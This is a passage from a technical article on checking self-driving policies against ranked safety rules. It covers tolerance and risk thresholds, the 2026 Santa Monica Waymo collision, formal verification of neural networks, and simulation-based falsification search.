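An obvious way to add one is to treat two paths as equal on the collision rule if their scores differ by no more than 5, then compare them on the next rule. This can go wrong:

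| Path | Collision score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 3 |
| B | 109 | 2 |
| C | 113 | 1 |

B beats A because their collision scores count as equal and B is more comfortable. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their collision scores differ by 8. Every path loses to another, so every policy fails.

Measuring the tolerance from the best achievable score removes the cycle. If the best collision score is 105, paths that score up to 110 remain candidates. That leaves A and B, and B wins on comfort. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* carries candidates from one rule to the next in this way. The fixed score bands of Halder and colleagues also avoid cycles, but two nearly equal scores can fall into different bands.

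The tolerance should also shrink to zero when the car can avoid a collision. Because the score is the square of the impact speed, 5 extra points at 12 m mean an impact about 0.2 m/s faster. If the best achievable score is 0, a policy that hits the pedestrian at 2.2 m/s when it could have stopped would still pass with the same 5-point tolerance.

### Outcomes that the rulebook does not rank

The comparative property forbids only manoeuvres that are strictly worse than an alternative. If the rulebook doesn't rank the policy's manoeuvre against an alternative, that alternative is not a counterexample. A stricter version would require the policy's manoeuvre to be at least as good as every alternative.

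The stricter version can be impossible to satisfy. In Censi and colleagues' obstacle example, the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past within the lane (*b*) against moving out of it (*c*). No path ranks above *b* or *c*, so a policy can choose either and satisfy the comparative property. But neither is at least as good as the other, so no policy could satisfy the stricter version.

The lenient version is also risky because leaving more rules unranked makes it easier to pass. Suppose a manufacturer leaves the collision rule and the line rule unranked in the pedestrian example. At 17 m, braking is better on the line rule and swerving is better on the collision rule, so neither ranks above the other, and a policy that brakes and hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s passes. A checker should therefore confirm that the rulebook strictly ranks the top rules before accepting a pass.

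### Compared with what?

So far, the comparison has used the best manoeuvre the car could physically perform. This standard is demanding because it relies on knowledge the policy may not have had.

Suppose the pedestrian is 17 m ahead and a parked lorry hides the next lane. The policy brakes and hits the pedestrian at 5 m/s. If the lane turns out to have been empty, swerving would have been better, and a check against the best physically possible manoeuvre would fail the policy. But the policy had no way to detect whether the lane was empty. If there had been an oncoming car in it, swerving would have caused a head-on crash.

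A fairer comparison allows only manoeuvres that the car could have chosen from the same sensor readings. The alternative must then do well across all the situations that could have produced those readings. In the earlier variation's energy scores, where lower is better, braking scores about 850 J whether or not a car is coming, while swerving scores about 16,900 J if a car is coming and zero if the lane is empty. Swerving is better on average only if the chance of an oncoming car is below about 5%. The check therefore requires a defensible estimate of that chance.

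Manufacturers can also compare the car with a model of an attentive human driver. This fits the legal standard of a competent and careful driver, but it can be much easier to pass. At 12 m, suppose that the car's sensors need an extra 0.1 s to recognise the pedestrian in the dark, and that a human's braking takes effect after 0.7 s:

| Comparator | Its collision score | Late-braking policy (150) |
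|---|---|---|
| Best physical manoeuvre | 105 | Fails |
| Best manoeuvre given the sensor readings | 129 | Fails |
| Modelled attentive human | 201 | Passes |

If the rulebook ranks every outcome, a policy that passes against the best physical manoeuvre also passes against the sensor-based and human benchmarks. A checker can therefore start with the physical comparison and use the sensor-based one to examine the failures. The human model can set a minimum standard, but a policy that outperforms a person may still break the priority order.

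### The collision in Santa Monica

The choice of comparator was central to the response to a real collision. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old pedestrian near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, puts the car's speed at 17 mph (27 km/h). The child had got out of a car queueing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV ahead. She reported minor injuries.

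Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The collision score is the square of the speed, so the modelled human's score would be more than five times the car's.

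The statement doesn't name the model. Waymo's published reference driver is NIEON, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. As described in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), NIEON responds after a delay that depends on when the situation becomes surprising, then brakes increasingly hard up to a maximum. It can also steer. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo sets how strict the comparison is by choosing the response time. This is similar to choosing a percentile of attentive drivers.

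A rough calculation shows how much the response time matters. If the car and the modelled human both braked at a constant 8 m/s², the human would have begun about a quarter of a second later than the car. Responding 0.1 s sooner would reduce the human's impact speed from 14 mph to about 12 mph, and responding 0.1 s later would raise it to about 16 mph. Waymo's figure is therefore hard to judge without its assumptions. The US road safety agency NHTSA asked the company for all its analyses and simulations of the incident, but the answers are blank in the public version of Waymo's reply.

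In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation on 28 January, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. The agency expects to examine how the system should behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Waymo's comparison concerns the response once the child appeared, so it doesn't address whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

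Driving 1 or 2 mph slower might have prevented the contact. The car braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before it hit the child. Since 17² − 6² = 253, equally hard braking from the same point would have stopped a car travelling at about 15.9 mph just before the point of impact. This estimate uses approximate published speeds and ignores the child's own movement, which would have brought her to a different place by the time a slower car arrived.

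The car may not have been breaking the speed limit. According to the NTSB, the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account on 3 March 2026. A comparison that included the car's approach would need a model of how a careful person drives past a queue of cars outside a school. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists requirements for a driver model, including that it perceive risk early enough to count as "careful".

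### When the outcome is uncertain

When outcomes are uncertain, a car that ranks the collision rule strictly first and compares options by their average scores would hardly move, because driving near people always carries some risk. Suppose the car can pass a cyclist with a one-in-a-million chance of contact, or stop in the road and wait with no chance of contact. It would choose to stop, no matter how long the delay or how many lesser rules it breaks.

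*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, also by Wongpiromsarn, addresses this by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. For a path *x*, the violation score *r*(*x*) is now uncertain because it depends on what other people do. The risk measure *ρ* summarises its possible values in one number, and the threshold *γ* is the amount of risk that the rule accepts. The new score is the excess,

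*r*risk(*x*) = max{*ρ*(*r*(*x*)) − *γ*, 0}.

All paths at or below the threshold score zero and count as equally good on that rule, so the next rule can decide between them. Common risk measures are:

- the average score;
- the worst possible score;
- value at risk, which at 99.9% is the lowest score that the path will not exceed with at least 99.9% probability;
- conditional value at risk, which at 99% is the average over the worst 1% of outcomes.

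Each rule can use a different risk measure. The theory requires only that if one path never scores worse than another, its risk is no higher. The excess scores then form an ordinary rulebook, so the ranking contains no cycles like the one among A, B and C. The comparative property stays the same, except that it uses excess scores instead of recorded ones.

Wongpiromsarn calls a path safe if it stays within the threshold on every rule, and proves that every safe path is optimal, because it scores zero on every rule and no path can score below zero. If at least one safe path exists, every optimal path is also safe, because any path that exceeds a threshold is strictly worse than the safe one.

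If the policy's path is "safe", meaning within every threshold, it satisfies the comparative property, and the checker doesn't need to search for alternatives. "Safe" is broader than usual here because it includes the rules on comfort and traffic flow. A path that avoids all danger by braking uncomfortably hard may not be safe in this sense, and the checker then has to compare it with the alternatives.

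The ranking holds with thresholds even when a collision is unavoidable. With a collision threshold of 0.25 and the pedestrian certain to be 12 m ahead, the three manoeuvres in the earlier table score 104.75, 149.75 and 224.75. None of them is safe, and full braking still ranks first.

### When slowing down raises the expected harm

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 m ahead. Usually nobody steps into the road. With probability 0.1%, somebody steps out whatever the car does. With probability 0.9%, somebody steps out if the car slows down at all, because they think it is letting them cross. With probability 1%, somebody steps out only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

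The car has four possible paths. It can hold its speed, slow down gently at 1 m/s², brake at 4.5 m/s² and stop just in time, or hold its speed while moving 1 m out of its lane. The collision score is again the square of the impact speed. Gentle braking over 25 m reduces the score from 225 to 225 − 2 × 1 × 25 = 175.

| Path | Chance that somebody steps out | Score if they do | Average | Average of worst 1% | Worst case |
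|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so the average score rises almost eightfold. Slowing down is better than holding speed only when the two are compared by their worst cases.

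Below the collision rule, the rulebook ranks lane keeping, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are not ranked against each other. With thresholds of zero for these lower rules, the best path depends on how the collision rule treats risk:

| Risk measure for collisions | Threshold | Best path |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | Brake to a stop |
| Average | 0.25 | Hold speed |
| Value at risk at 99.9% | 0 | Hold speed |
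| Worst case | 0 | Brake to a stop |
| Worst case | 200 | Slow down gently |

If the lane-keeping threshold allows the car to move over by 1 m, moving over becomes the best path wherever the table lists braking to a stop or slowing down. The example has no rule about oncoming traffic, though. Wongpiromsarn says a real case in Romania inspired the example, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

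Some of these settings would be hard to defend. A worst-case threshold of 200 allows an impact at 14 m/s. Value at risk at 99.9% does not measure how bad the remaining 0.1% of outcomes are. It also applies to each encounter separately, so a car that passed 100 such groups a day could hit somebody about every ten days and still meet the threshold. The probabilities are illustrative, but a manufacturer setting a real threshold has to consider how often the situation will occur.

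The result about slowing down also depends on those probabilities, because gentle slowing raises the average score only if the chance that it leads somebody to step into the road is above about 0.03%. The example assumes 0.9%. The four paths are also fixed plans, whereas a real car that had slowed down could brake harder when somebody stepped out, which is a large part of the reason for slowing down near pedestrians. The example is therefore a poor argument against slowing down.

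Recorded movements could mislead a checker here too, as they did with the van following closely behind. If a pedestrian takes gentle slowing as an invitation to cross and the car hits them, the score is 175. Replaying the recording with the car holding its speed gives 225, although that pedestrian would probably have stayed on the pavement if the car had not slowed. In the example, nine out of ten collisions on the slowing path happen because the pedestrian responds to the slowing in this way.

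## Proving limits on what the network can output

Checking the comparative property means determining whether the car could have done anything that ranks above what the policy chose. Tools that verify neural networks use the trained weights to check only whether any input within given ranges can push the output past a fixed limit. Engineers therefore have to work out beforehand what the priority order requires in each range of situations.

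### From a priority order to limits on outputs

This takes only arithmetic for the pedestrian example. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the next lane is empty, and the collision rule ranks above the line rule. Suppose also that the car holds the braking and steering the network first chooses.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Best manoeuvre | Limit to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 21 m | Stop in the lane | Braking of at least 7.8 m/s², without leaving the lane |
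| 16 to 18.5 m | Swerve over the double line | Sideways acceleration of at least 6.9 m/s² |
| 10 to 14 m | Brake fully, since a collision is unavoidable | Braking of at least 7.75 m/s² |

Each limit has to be strict enough for the hardest case in its range. Braking at 6.9 m/s² would stop the car from 21 m but not from 19 m, so the higher braking figure applies to the whole range. Narrower ranges would make the limits match the priority order more closely but require more proofs.

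The limit for 10 to 14 m includes a small tolerance. A car that brakes at *b* from distance *d* gets a collision score of 225 − 2*b*(*d* − 4.5). Braking at 7.75 m/s² instead of 8 adds at most 4.75 points to the score in this range, which is less than the 5-point tolerance in the earlier example.

The table leaves out distances close to 14.7 m because an ordinary ReLU network that outputs braking and steering directly cannot choose the best manoeuvre at all of them. (ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.) Just below 14.7 m, the best manoeuvre is full braking with no steering. Just above it, the car has to steer as hard as it can and brake with the remaining grip. The network's output changes continuously with its input, so it must pass through values in between, such as partial steering that still hits the pedestrian.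 A policy that scores a list of manoeuvres and picks the best one can choose correctly at every distance, because it can switch abruptly from one manoeuvre to another.

ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision, makes its choices this way and has become the standard test case for this type of check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest that still uses it as a benchmark. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and produces five outputs, the lowest of which determines the turn advice.

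The contest checks ten properties from the 2017 work on Reluplex, an early solver. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check.

A property of this kind could require that "no turn" never gets the lowest of the five scores when another aircraft is approaching from ahead within certain ranges of distance and speed. A counterexample would be any input in those ranges for which "no turn" scores lower than the other four outputs. For a driving policy that chooses the manoeuvre with the highest score, the equivalent requirement is that "swerve" scores highest whenever the pedestrian is 16 to 18.5 m ahead and the next lane is empty.

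Engineers can also build part of the rulebook into the network that they check. In a power-grid benchmark, the first part of the network predicts how to run the grid, and extra layers calculate how far the prediction violates each physical constraint, so a tool can bound the violation. For driving, extra layers could turn a planned path into a collision score. Engineers would then not have to translate the rulebook into braking limits by hand, but the added calculations often involve multiplication or trigonometry, which are harder to bound than ReLUs.

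### Bound propagation by hand

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose it takes the distance *d* in metres and calculates its braking in m/s² as follows:

*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − 10)

*h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 12)

braking = 8 − 0.1*h*₁ + 0.1*h*₂

The task is to prove that braking is at least 7.75 for every distance from 10 to 14 m. The simplest form of bound propagation pushes this range through the network one step at a time:

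1. *d* − 10 lies between 0 and 4, so *h*₁ does too.
2. *d* − 12 lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. Braking is lowest when *h*₁ is 4 and *h*₂ is 0, which gives 7.6. It is highest when *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 2, which gives 8.2.

The network's true outputs run from 7.8 to 8, so it meets the requirement, but a lower bound of 7.6 isn't high enough to prove this. The bound is too low because it combines two values that never occur together: *h*₁ = 4, which occurs only at 14 m, and *h*₂ = 0, which occurs only at 12 m or less.

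Cutting the range into pieces tightens the bound. From 10 to 12 m, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 7.8. Beyond 12 m, a piece *w* metres long gives a lower bound of 7.8 − 0.1*w*, so half-metre pieces are short enough for the proof, which takes five pieces in total. With four inputs instead of one, cutting each range into ten pieces would make 10,000 boxes.

### Tighter bounds and exact answers

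The CROWN family of methods loses less information because it describes each neuron by straight lines that depend on the input, instead of by two fixed numbers. Between 10 and 14 m, the first neuron is always on, so *h*₁ is exactly *d* − 10. The second neuron switches on at 12 m, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

*α*(*d* − 12) ≤ *h*₂ ≤ ½(*d* − 12) + 1.

The lower line is valid for any slope *α* from 0 to 1. Putting it into the formula for braking gives

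braking ≥ 8 − 0.1(*d* − 10) + 0.1*α*(*d* − 12).

The smallest value on the right is 7.6 with a slope of 0, as before, and 7.7 with a slope of 0.5. With a slope of 1, the terms containing *d* cancel, so the bound is 7.8 at every distance, which proves the requirement without splitting. A version called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to find the best bound.

In a larger network, even the best slopes usually leave a gap. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases. In the example, the second neuron is off in one case, so *d* is at most 12, and on in the other. Within each case the network is a linear formula, and the lower bound is exactly 7.8 in both. The tool drops any case whose bound satisfies the requirement and splits the others again. β-CROWN, another version, also uses each case's on/off assumption to calculate the bounds.

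Exact solvers treat the same on-or-off choices as unknowns. Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method, gives each undecided neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1 and searches for an input that breaks the limit. Other solvers, such as NeuralSAT, borrow techniques from programs that solve logic puzzles. NeuralSAT records combinations of choices it has found to be impossible so that it doesn't try them again. An exact solver eventually finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. However, 300 undecided neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the solver can only sometimes avoid searching most of them.

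Results from the 2026 contest suggest how much case splitting adds. One entry, SuperSimple, omitted it by design, searching for counterexamples and then trying CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

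So far we have assumed that the car sticks to its first decision, but a real policy decides again many times a second. It might brake at 7.8 m/s² when the pedestrian is 14 m ahead, then release the brakes at 9 m.

For a simple emergency, engineers can rule this out by proving the limit over a larger range that includes every distance and speed a braking car passes through on the way to the pedestrian. If the network brakes at 7.75 m/s² or more in all of those states, each decision leads to another state where the limit holds, so the car keeps braking until it stops or hits the pedestrian. One of the contest's benchmarks applies this idea to control systems with two to six state variables. The tool has to prove that no single step leads out of a safe set, and that proof covers any number of steps.

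If engineers don't know such a set, they can bound the vehicle's future states step by step. Starting from a range of states, a tool bounds the network's output, uses a model of the vehicle to bound the next states, and repeats. Any overestimate at one step carries into the starting range for the next.

A steering example shows how quickly a calculated range can become too wide. Suppose a car is up to 1 m to the left or right of its lane centre, and at every step the network corrects half of the remaining error. After five steps, the real car is within about 3 cm of the centre. A crude calculation adds the range of positions, −1 to 1 m, to the range of corrections, −0.5 to 0.5 m, and gets −1.5 to 1.5 m after one step. After five steps, its range extends 7.6 m to each side. The range grows because the calculation combines a car on the far left with the correction for a car on the far right.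 Better tools avoid much of this growth by tracking how the correction depends on the position.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four such tools on 12 problems. In one, a car follows another at about 30 m/s with a gap of 79 to 100 m, and the car ahead starts to slow down at about 2 m/s². The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. All four tools took no more than about three seconds to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 s, although one of them assumed that the network updates continuously instead of every 0.1 s. The situation is mild, with a single lane and nothing to choose between, so it doesn't test whether a controller follows a priority order.

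Other problems were harder. For a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, simulations looked stable, but the range of positions calculated by one tool, CORA, "explodes over time", and none of the tools could prove the full requirement. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, took nearly an hour on a drone problem, with the starting range split into 1,024 pieces. Training a controller to be robust against small changes in its input can make verification faster. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA verified such a controller in 2.3 s, compared with 412 s for one trained in the usual way.

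A closed-loop check can also find dangers that depend on whoever carries out the network's decisions. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend. Sasaki and colleagues tested it from four starting rates of descent. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stayed apart in two of the four cases and found near-collisions in the other two. With the same networks but the worst permitted acceleration, only one case was safe. In a car, a separate controller carries out the network's decisions by following the planned path, so a closed-loop proof has to include that controller.

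None of the controllers in these problems has more than about a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. Marzari and colleagues also note that the overestimates grow with the length of time covered. An emergency lasts only a second or two, which limits this growth, but the traffic around the car adds many more state variables than a docking spacecraft has.

### When the input is a camera image

All these proofs start from a range of physical quantities, such as distances of 10 to 14 m. A planner that receives a list of nearby objects takes such quantities as input, but a network that receives camera images takes thousands of pixel values. Nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that show a pedestrian 10 to 14 m away, in any clothing, pose and light.

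Researchers usually take on the easier problem of verifying the network on one image whose pixels may each become slightly brighter or darker. A typical limit in the contest is 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. Another benchmark uses camera movements instead, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such proofs show that tiny changes don't disrupt the network's output, but they don't cover a different pedestrian or a darker street.

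Raising the pixel limit doesn't solve the problem. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set large enough to include a night-time version of the scene also includes images that no camera could produce. The network may well do something wrong on one of these images, and the proof then fails because of an image the car would never encounter.

Another approach puts an image-generating network in front of the network being checked. In one of the contest's benchmarks, the generator produces a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers: the vehicle's distance and four values that describe the surroundings. The combined network has only these five inputs, so engineers can again specify a range of distances. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce for that range. If the generator can't produce an image of a person pushing a bicycle,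 the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Steering through fog, night and low sun

Ghalan and colleagues built a set of images that is realistic and small enough to verify. They trained networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator using only a front camera, on a highway loop and on a city road with tighter bends. A separate controller held the speed at 8.94 m/s (32 km/h).

For each road, smaller networks learned to imitate a larger one that had already been trained, because small networks are easier to verify. One small network learned only from clear conditions, and another learned from clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The two small networks for the highway have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the two for the city road have 50,944 and 101,888.

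At each of many positions along the road, which the study calls poses, the simulator produced a clear image and an image of the same view in, say, fog. The verified set consists of all blends of the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*clear + *s*(*x*fog − *x*clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

The strength *s* is the only unknown at each pose, so the tool handles one number instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers split the range of *s* into 16 pieces and ran basic CROWN on each. The more elaborate α-CROWN took much longer and gained almost nothing, because each piece was already so narrow.

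To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they started from the lane. It is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. A constant steering error Δ*δ*, in radians, moves the car sideways by

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δ*δ* / 2*L*,

where *v* is the speed, *T* is how long the error lasts and *L* = 3.005 m is the distance between the axles. For *T* they used 1.85 s, which they chose by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and then kept for the city road. An error of about 0.84° for that long uses up the whole 0.668 m. A network passes if the average change in its steering along the road, compared with the clear images, can't exceed this limit. Testing the worst single image instead would have rejected networks that drive well.

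On the highway, the verification results matched the driving results in all six cases with a disturbance. The city road results were more informative. The calculation covered 133 poses and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Each pose could have its own strength, so even ten strengths per pose would give 10¹³³ combinations. The table lists four of the six cases and gives the steering change as a multiple of the limit.

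| Training | Condition | Driving at full strength | Change at full strength | Worst change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | 0.69 | 1.01, at strength 0.41 |
| Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | 0.37 | 1.87, at strength 0.60 |
| All four conditions | Fog | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.18, with strengths that vary along the road |
| All four conditions | Night | Stayed in the lane | Below 1 | 1.21, with strengths that vary along the road |

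If the researchers had checked only the full-strength images, the network trained only in clear conditions would have passed in both fog and low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. But driving in full-strength fog and low sun also revealed the failures, because the car left its lane on every lap. It never encountered the half-strength blends that supposedly explain why it failed. More likely, the average hid large errors on particular bends, or the car drifted to positions where the researchers had captured no images. The bound gave the right result in both conditions, but perhaps not for the right reason.

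The network trained in all four conditions was the only one whose bounds revealed a problem that driving hadn't. It stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the researchers found patterns of fog and darkness, changing from pose to pose, that would push its average steering past the limit. The network does produce these steering outputs, so the result isn't due to loose bounds. However, no one has tested the patterns in a drive. The simulator can't vary the weather from one pose to the next, and real fog is unlikely to change in exactly the way needed to push the steering to one side every time.

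The remaining case on the city road shows a weakness in the criterion. The same network passed verification in low sun, where it used the entire margin and put the car's centre 0.67 m from the middle of the lane, but didn't pass at night, when it strayed by only 0.3 m. The bound measures only how much a condition changes the steering, so it leaves out errors the network already makes in clear weather.

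The blends are also only approximately realistic. Thin fog hides distant objects much more than near ones, while a half-strength blend fades everything towards the dense-fog image by the same proportion. Rain was impossible to include because CARLA renders it with random elements.

The study therefore supports a narrow claim about steering alone, at low speed, on two simulated roads, with a reaction time fitted to one of them. It doesn't check a priority order, and its method would need two changes before it could. First, it would need a measure other than an average over a lap, because one bad second in an emergency can cause a crash. Second, it would need another way to vary positions, because blending images works only for light and weather. Blending an image of a pedestrian at 10 m with one at 14 m produces two transparent pedestrians rather than one at 12 m. Engineers would have to either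 render the pedestrian at many closely spaced distances, which would still leave the distances in between unproven, or use an image generator and justify its images.

### How far the tools are from a real driving policy

Verification tools have improved quickly. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won the main track by settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). It found proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182.

 

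That success rate is a poor guide to how well the tools would work on driving policies, because people choose benchmark problems that tools have some hope of solving. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. The contest's transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent driving policies, are far smaller. The two that classify images have about 70,000 parameters each and only two or three layers. The benchmark's designers simplified them because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. The simplified versions classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

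Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less capable. One benchmark uses image classifiers that researchers trained to resist small pixel changes. With changes of up to 2/255, the more accurate of two such networks classifies 85% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays the same for 60%. With changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network classifies 58% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove this for 35%. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 5% of the 60,000 checks across all six networks ran out of time.

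Manufacturers seldom publish the size of the networks in their cars, so the gap between those networks and the ones that can be verified is hard to measure. The larger networks that Ghalan and colleagues used for teaching follow the 2016 PilotNet design and have about 107,000 ReLU neurons. Their largest verified network is nearly that size, so verification can now handle a steering network roughly the size of PilotNet, provided that only one number varies in each image. Some policies, such as Waymo's EMMA, are built on language models, which commonly have billions of parameters. Sasaki and colleagues say that current methods can't handle the very large networks in many real applications.

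A safety case that relies on such a proof also has to show why the tool can be trusted. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The count doesn't separate false proofs, which are more dangerous in a safety case, from faulty counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers would like tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Some tools have modes that don't offer proofs at all, such as SobolBox, which can report that a property holds after sampling the network's outputs. Its developer describes those results as unsound.

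Rounding also creates doubt, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the computer in a car rounds every result. The contest's organisers had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding could change the verdict. For a braking requirement, engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

For now, a proof about priorities is most realistic for a small network that receives distances and speeds and chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, much like ACAS Xu. The proof would assume that the car's perception system measures those distances within a stated error, and the safety case would need separate evidence for that. A proof about a small network trained to imitate a large policy applies only if the small network drives the car. A proof also covers only the exact weights the tool checked, so the manufacturer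 has to repeat it after every update that changes them.

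## Searching simulations for broken priorities

Falsification searches simulated drives for one that breaks the specification. It treats the policy as a black box, so it works on any policy that can drive in a simulator, including the many real driving policies that are much too large for verification tools.

### The falsification loop

ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, the guide to the benchmark's software, sets out the search as a loop:

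1. A sampler picks values for the adjustable parameters of a scenario.
2. A simulator runs the scenario with those values while the policy drives the car.
3. A program scores the recorded rollout against the rulebook.
4. The sampler uses the result to choose the next values, and the loop starts again.

The scenario is a program in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. A Scenic program can give ranges for details that an ordinary test file would fix. In a sample program from Chang and colleagues, two cars meet at a four-way intersection. The program picks the intersection and the lane at random, and the other car's speed can range from 7 to 10 m/s. For the pedestrian example, a program might vary the distance from 10 to 40 m, along with the car's speed and the grip of the road.

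To connect a policy, an engineer writes a function that returns the throttle, brake and steering for the next time step. The sampler can come from VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for checking systems that contain neural networks. VerifAI offers simple samplers, which ignore earlier results, and active samplers, which use those results to choose the next sample.

### A sampler for ranked rules

One of the active samplers treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has to divide their coins between the one that has paid best so far and those they have hardly tried. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues adapted this idea to rulebooks in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021).

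Their sampler cuts the range of each parameter into equal buckets and treats each bucket as a slot machine. With a single rule, it gives every bucket the value

*Q* = *μ* + √((2 / *T*) ln *t*),

where *μ* is the share of runs in that bucket that broke the rule, *T* is the number of runs in the bucket and *t* is the number of runs so far. It then samples from the bucket with the highest *Q*. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has had 40 runs and half of them broke the rule, while another has had five runs and one broke it. The first bucket's value is 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 and the second's is 0.2 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the sampler tries the second. The bonus for being little explored shrinks as the runs accumulate.

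With several ranked rules, the sampler also has to compare failures by severity. It records which combination of rules each run broke and keeps a combination only as long as it has found no worse one. It rewards buckets that produce the combinations it keeps, so the search moves towards more serious failures.

Viswanadha and colleagues tested this kind of search at a simulated crossroads with five other vehicles and a separate rule for keeping away from each one. With the rules ranked, the search found runs that broke all five rules when it ran five simulations in parallel, and four rules when it ran one at a time. Without a ranking, it found runs that broke four rules in parallel and three one at a time. When the researchers merged the rules into a single condition, violated only if all five were broken, the search found no violations, because breaking four earned no reward. That test also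 used a different sampler, which may explain part of the difference.

### The error value and what it misses

In *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (2024), Chang, Xu and colleagues point out that the 2021 sampler discards too much information. Suppose a rulebook has five strictly ranked rules, and the search first finds a run that breaks the lower four, then one that breaks only the top rule. Because the second run outranks the first, the sampler discards its information about how to break the lower four, although combining information from both runs might lead to one that breaks all five.

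Their sampler keeps both by giving every run an error value. Each rule has a weight of 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. In the example above, one run scores 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 and the other scores 16. Both affect where the sampler searches next, and the more serious one counts slightly more. The new sampler had a higher average error value than the 2021 sampler in eight of ten comparisons.

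A rulebook for the pedestrian example could rank collision first, the line rule and the speed limit tied for second, and comfort last. Collision has three rules below it and weighs 8. The line rule and the speed limit weigh 2 each, and comfort weighs 1. At 17 m, swerving breaks the line and comfort rules and scores 3, while full braking breaks the collision and comfort rules and scores 9.

The error value fails once a collision is unavoidable, because it ignores severity. With the pedestrian 12 m ahead, the car hits them at about 10 m/s if it brakes fully and at 15 m/s if it holds speed. Both manoeuvres score 8 for breaking the collision rule, but full braking also breaks the comfort rule, which raises its total to 9. A sampler guided by the error value would therefore rank full braking, the correct manoeuvre, as the worse failure.

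An engineer could reduce the problem by splitting the collision rule into bands by impact speed. Suppose the top three rules forbid impacts above 12 m/s, impacts above 5 m/s and any impact, in that order, with weights of 32, 16 and 8. Holding speed then breaks all three and scores 56, while full braking breaks only the second and third, plus the comfort rule, and scores 25.

The error value also ranks rules that the rulebook leaves unranked relative to each other. If one such rule has five rules below it and the other has none, their weights are 32 and 1.

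### Priorities that change during a drive

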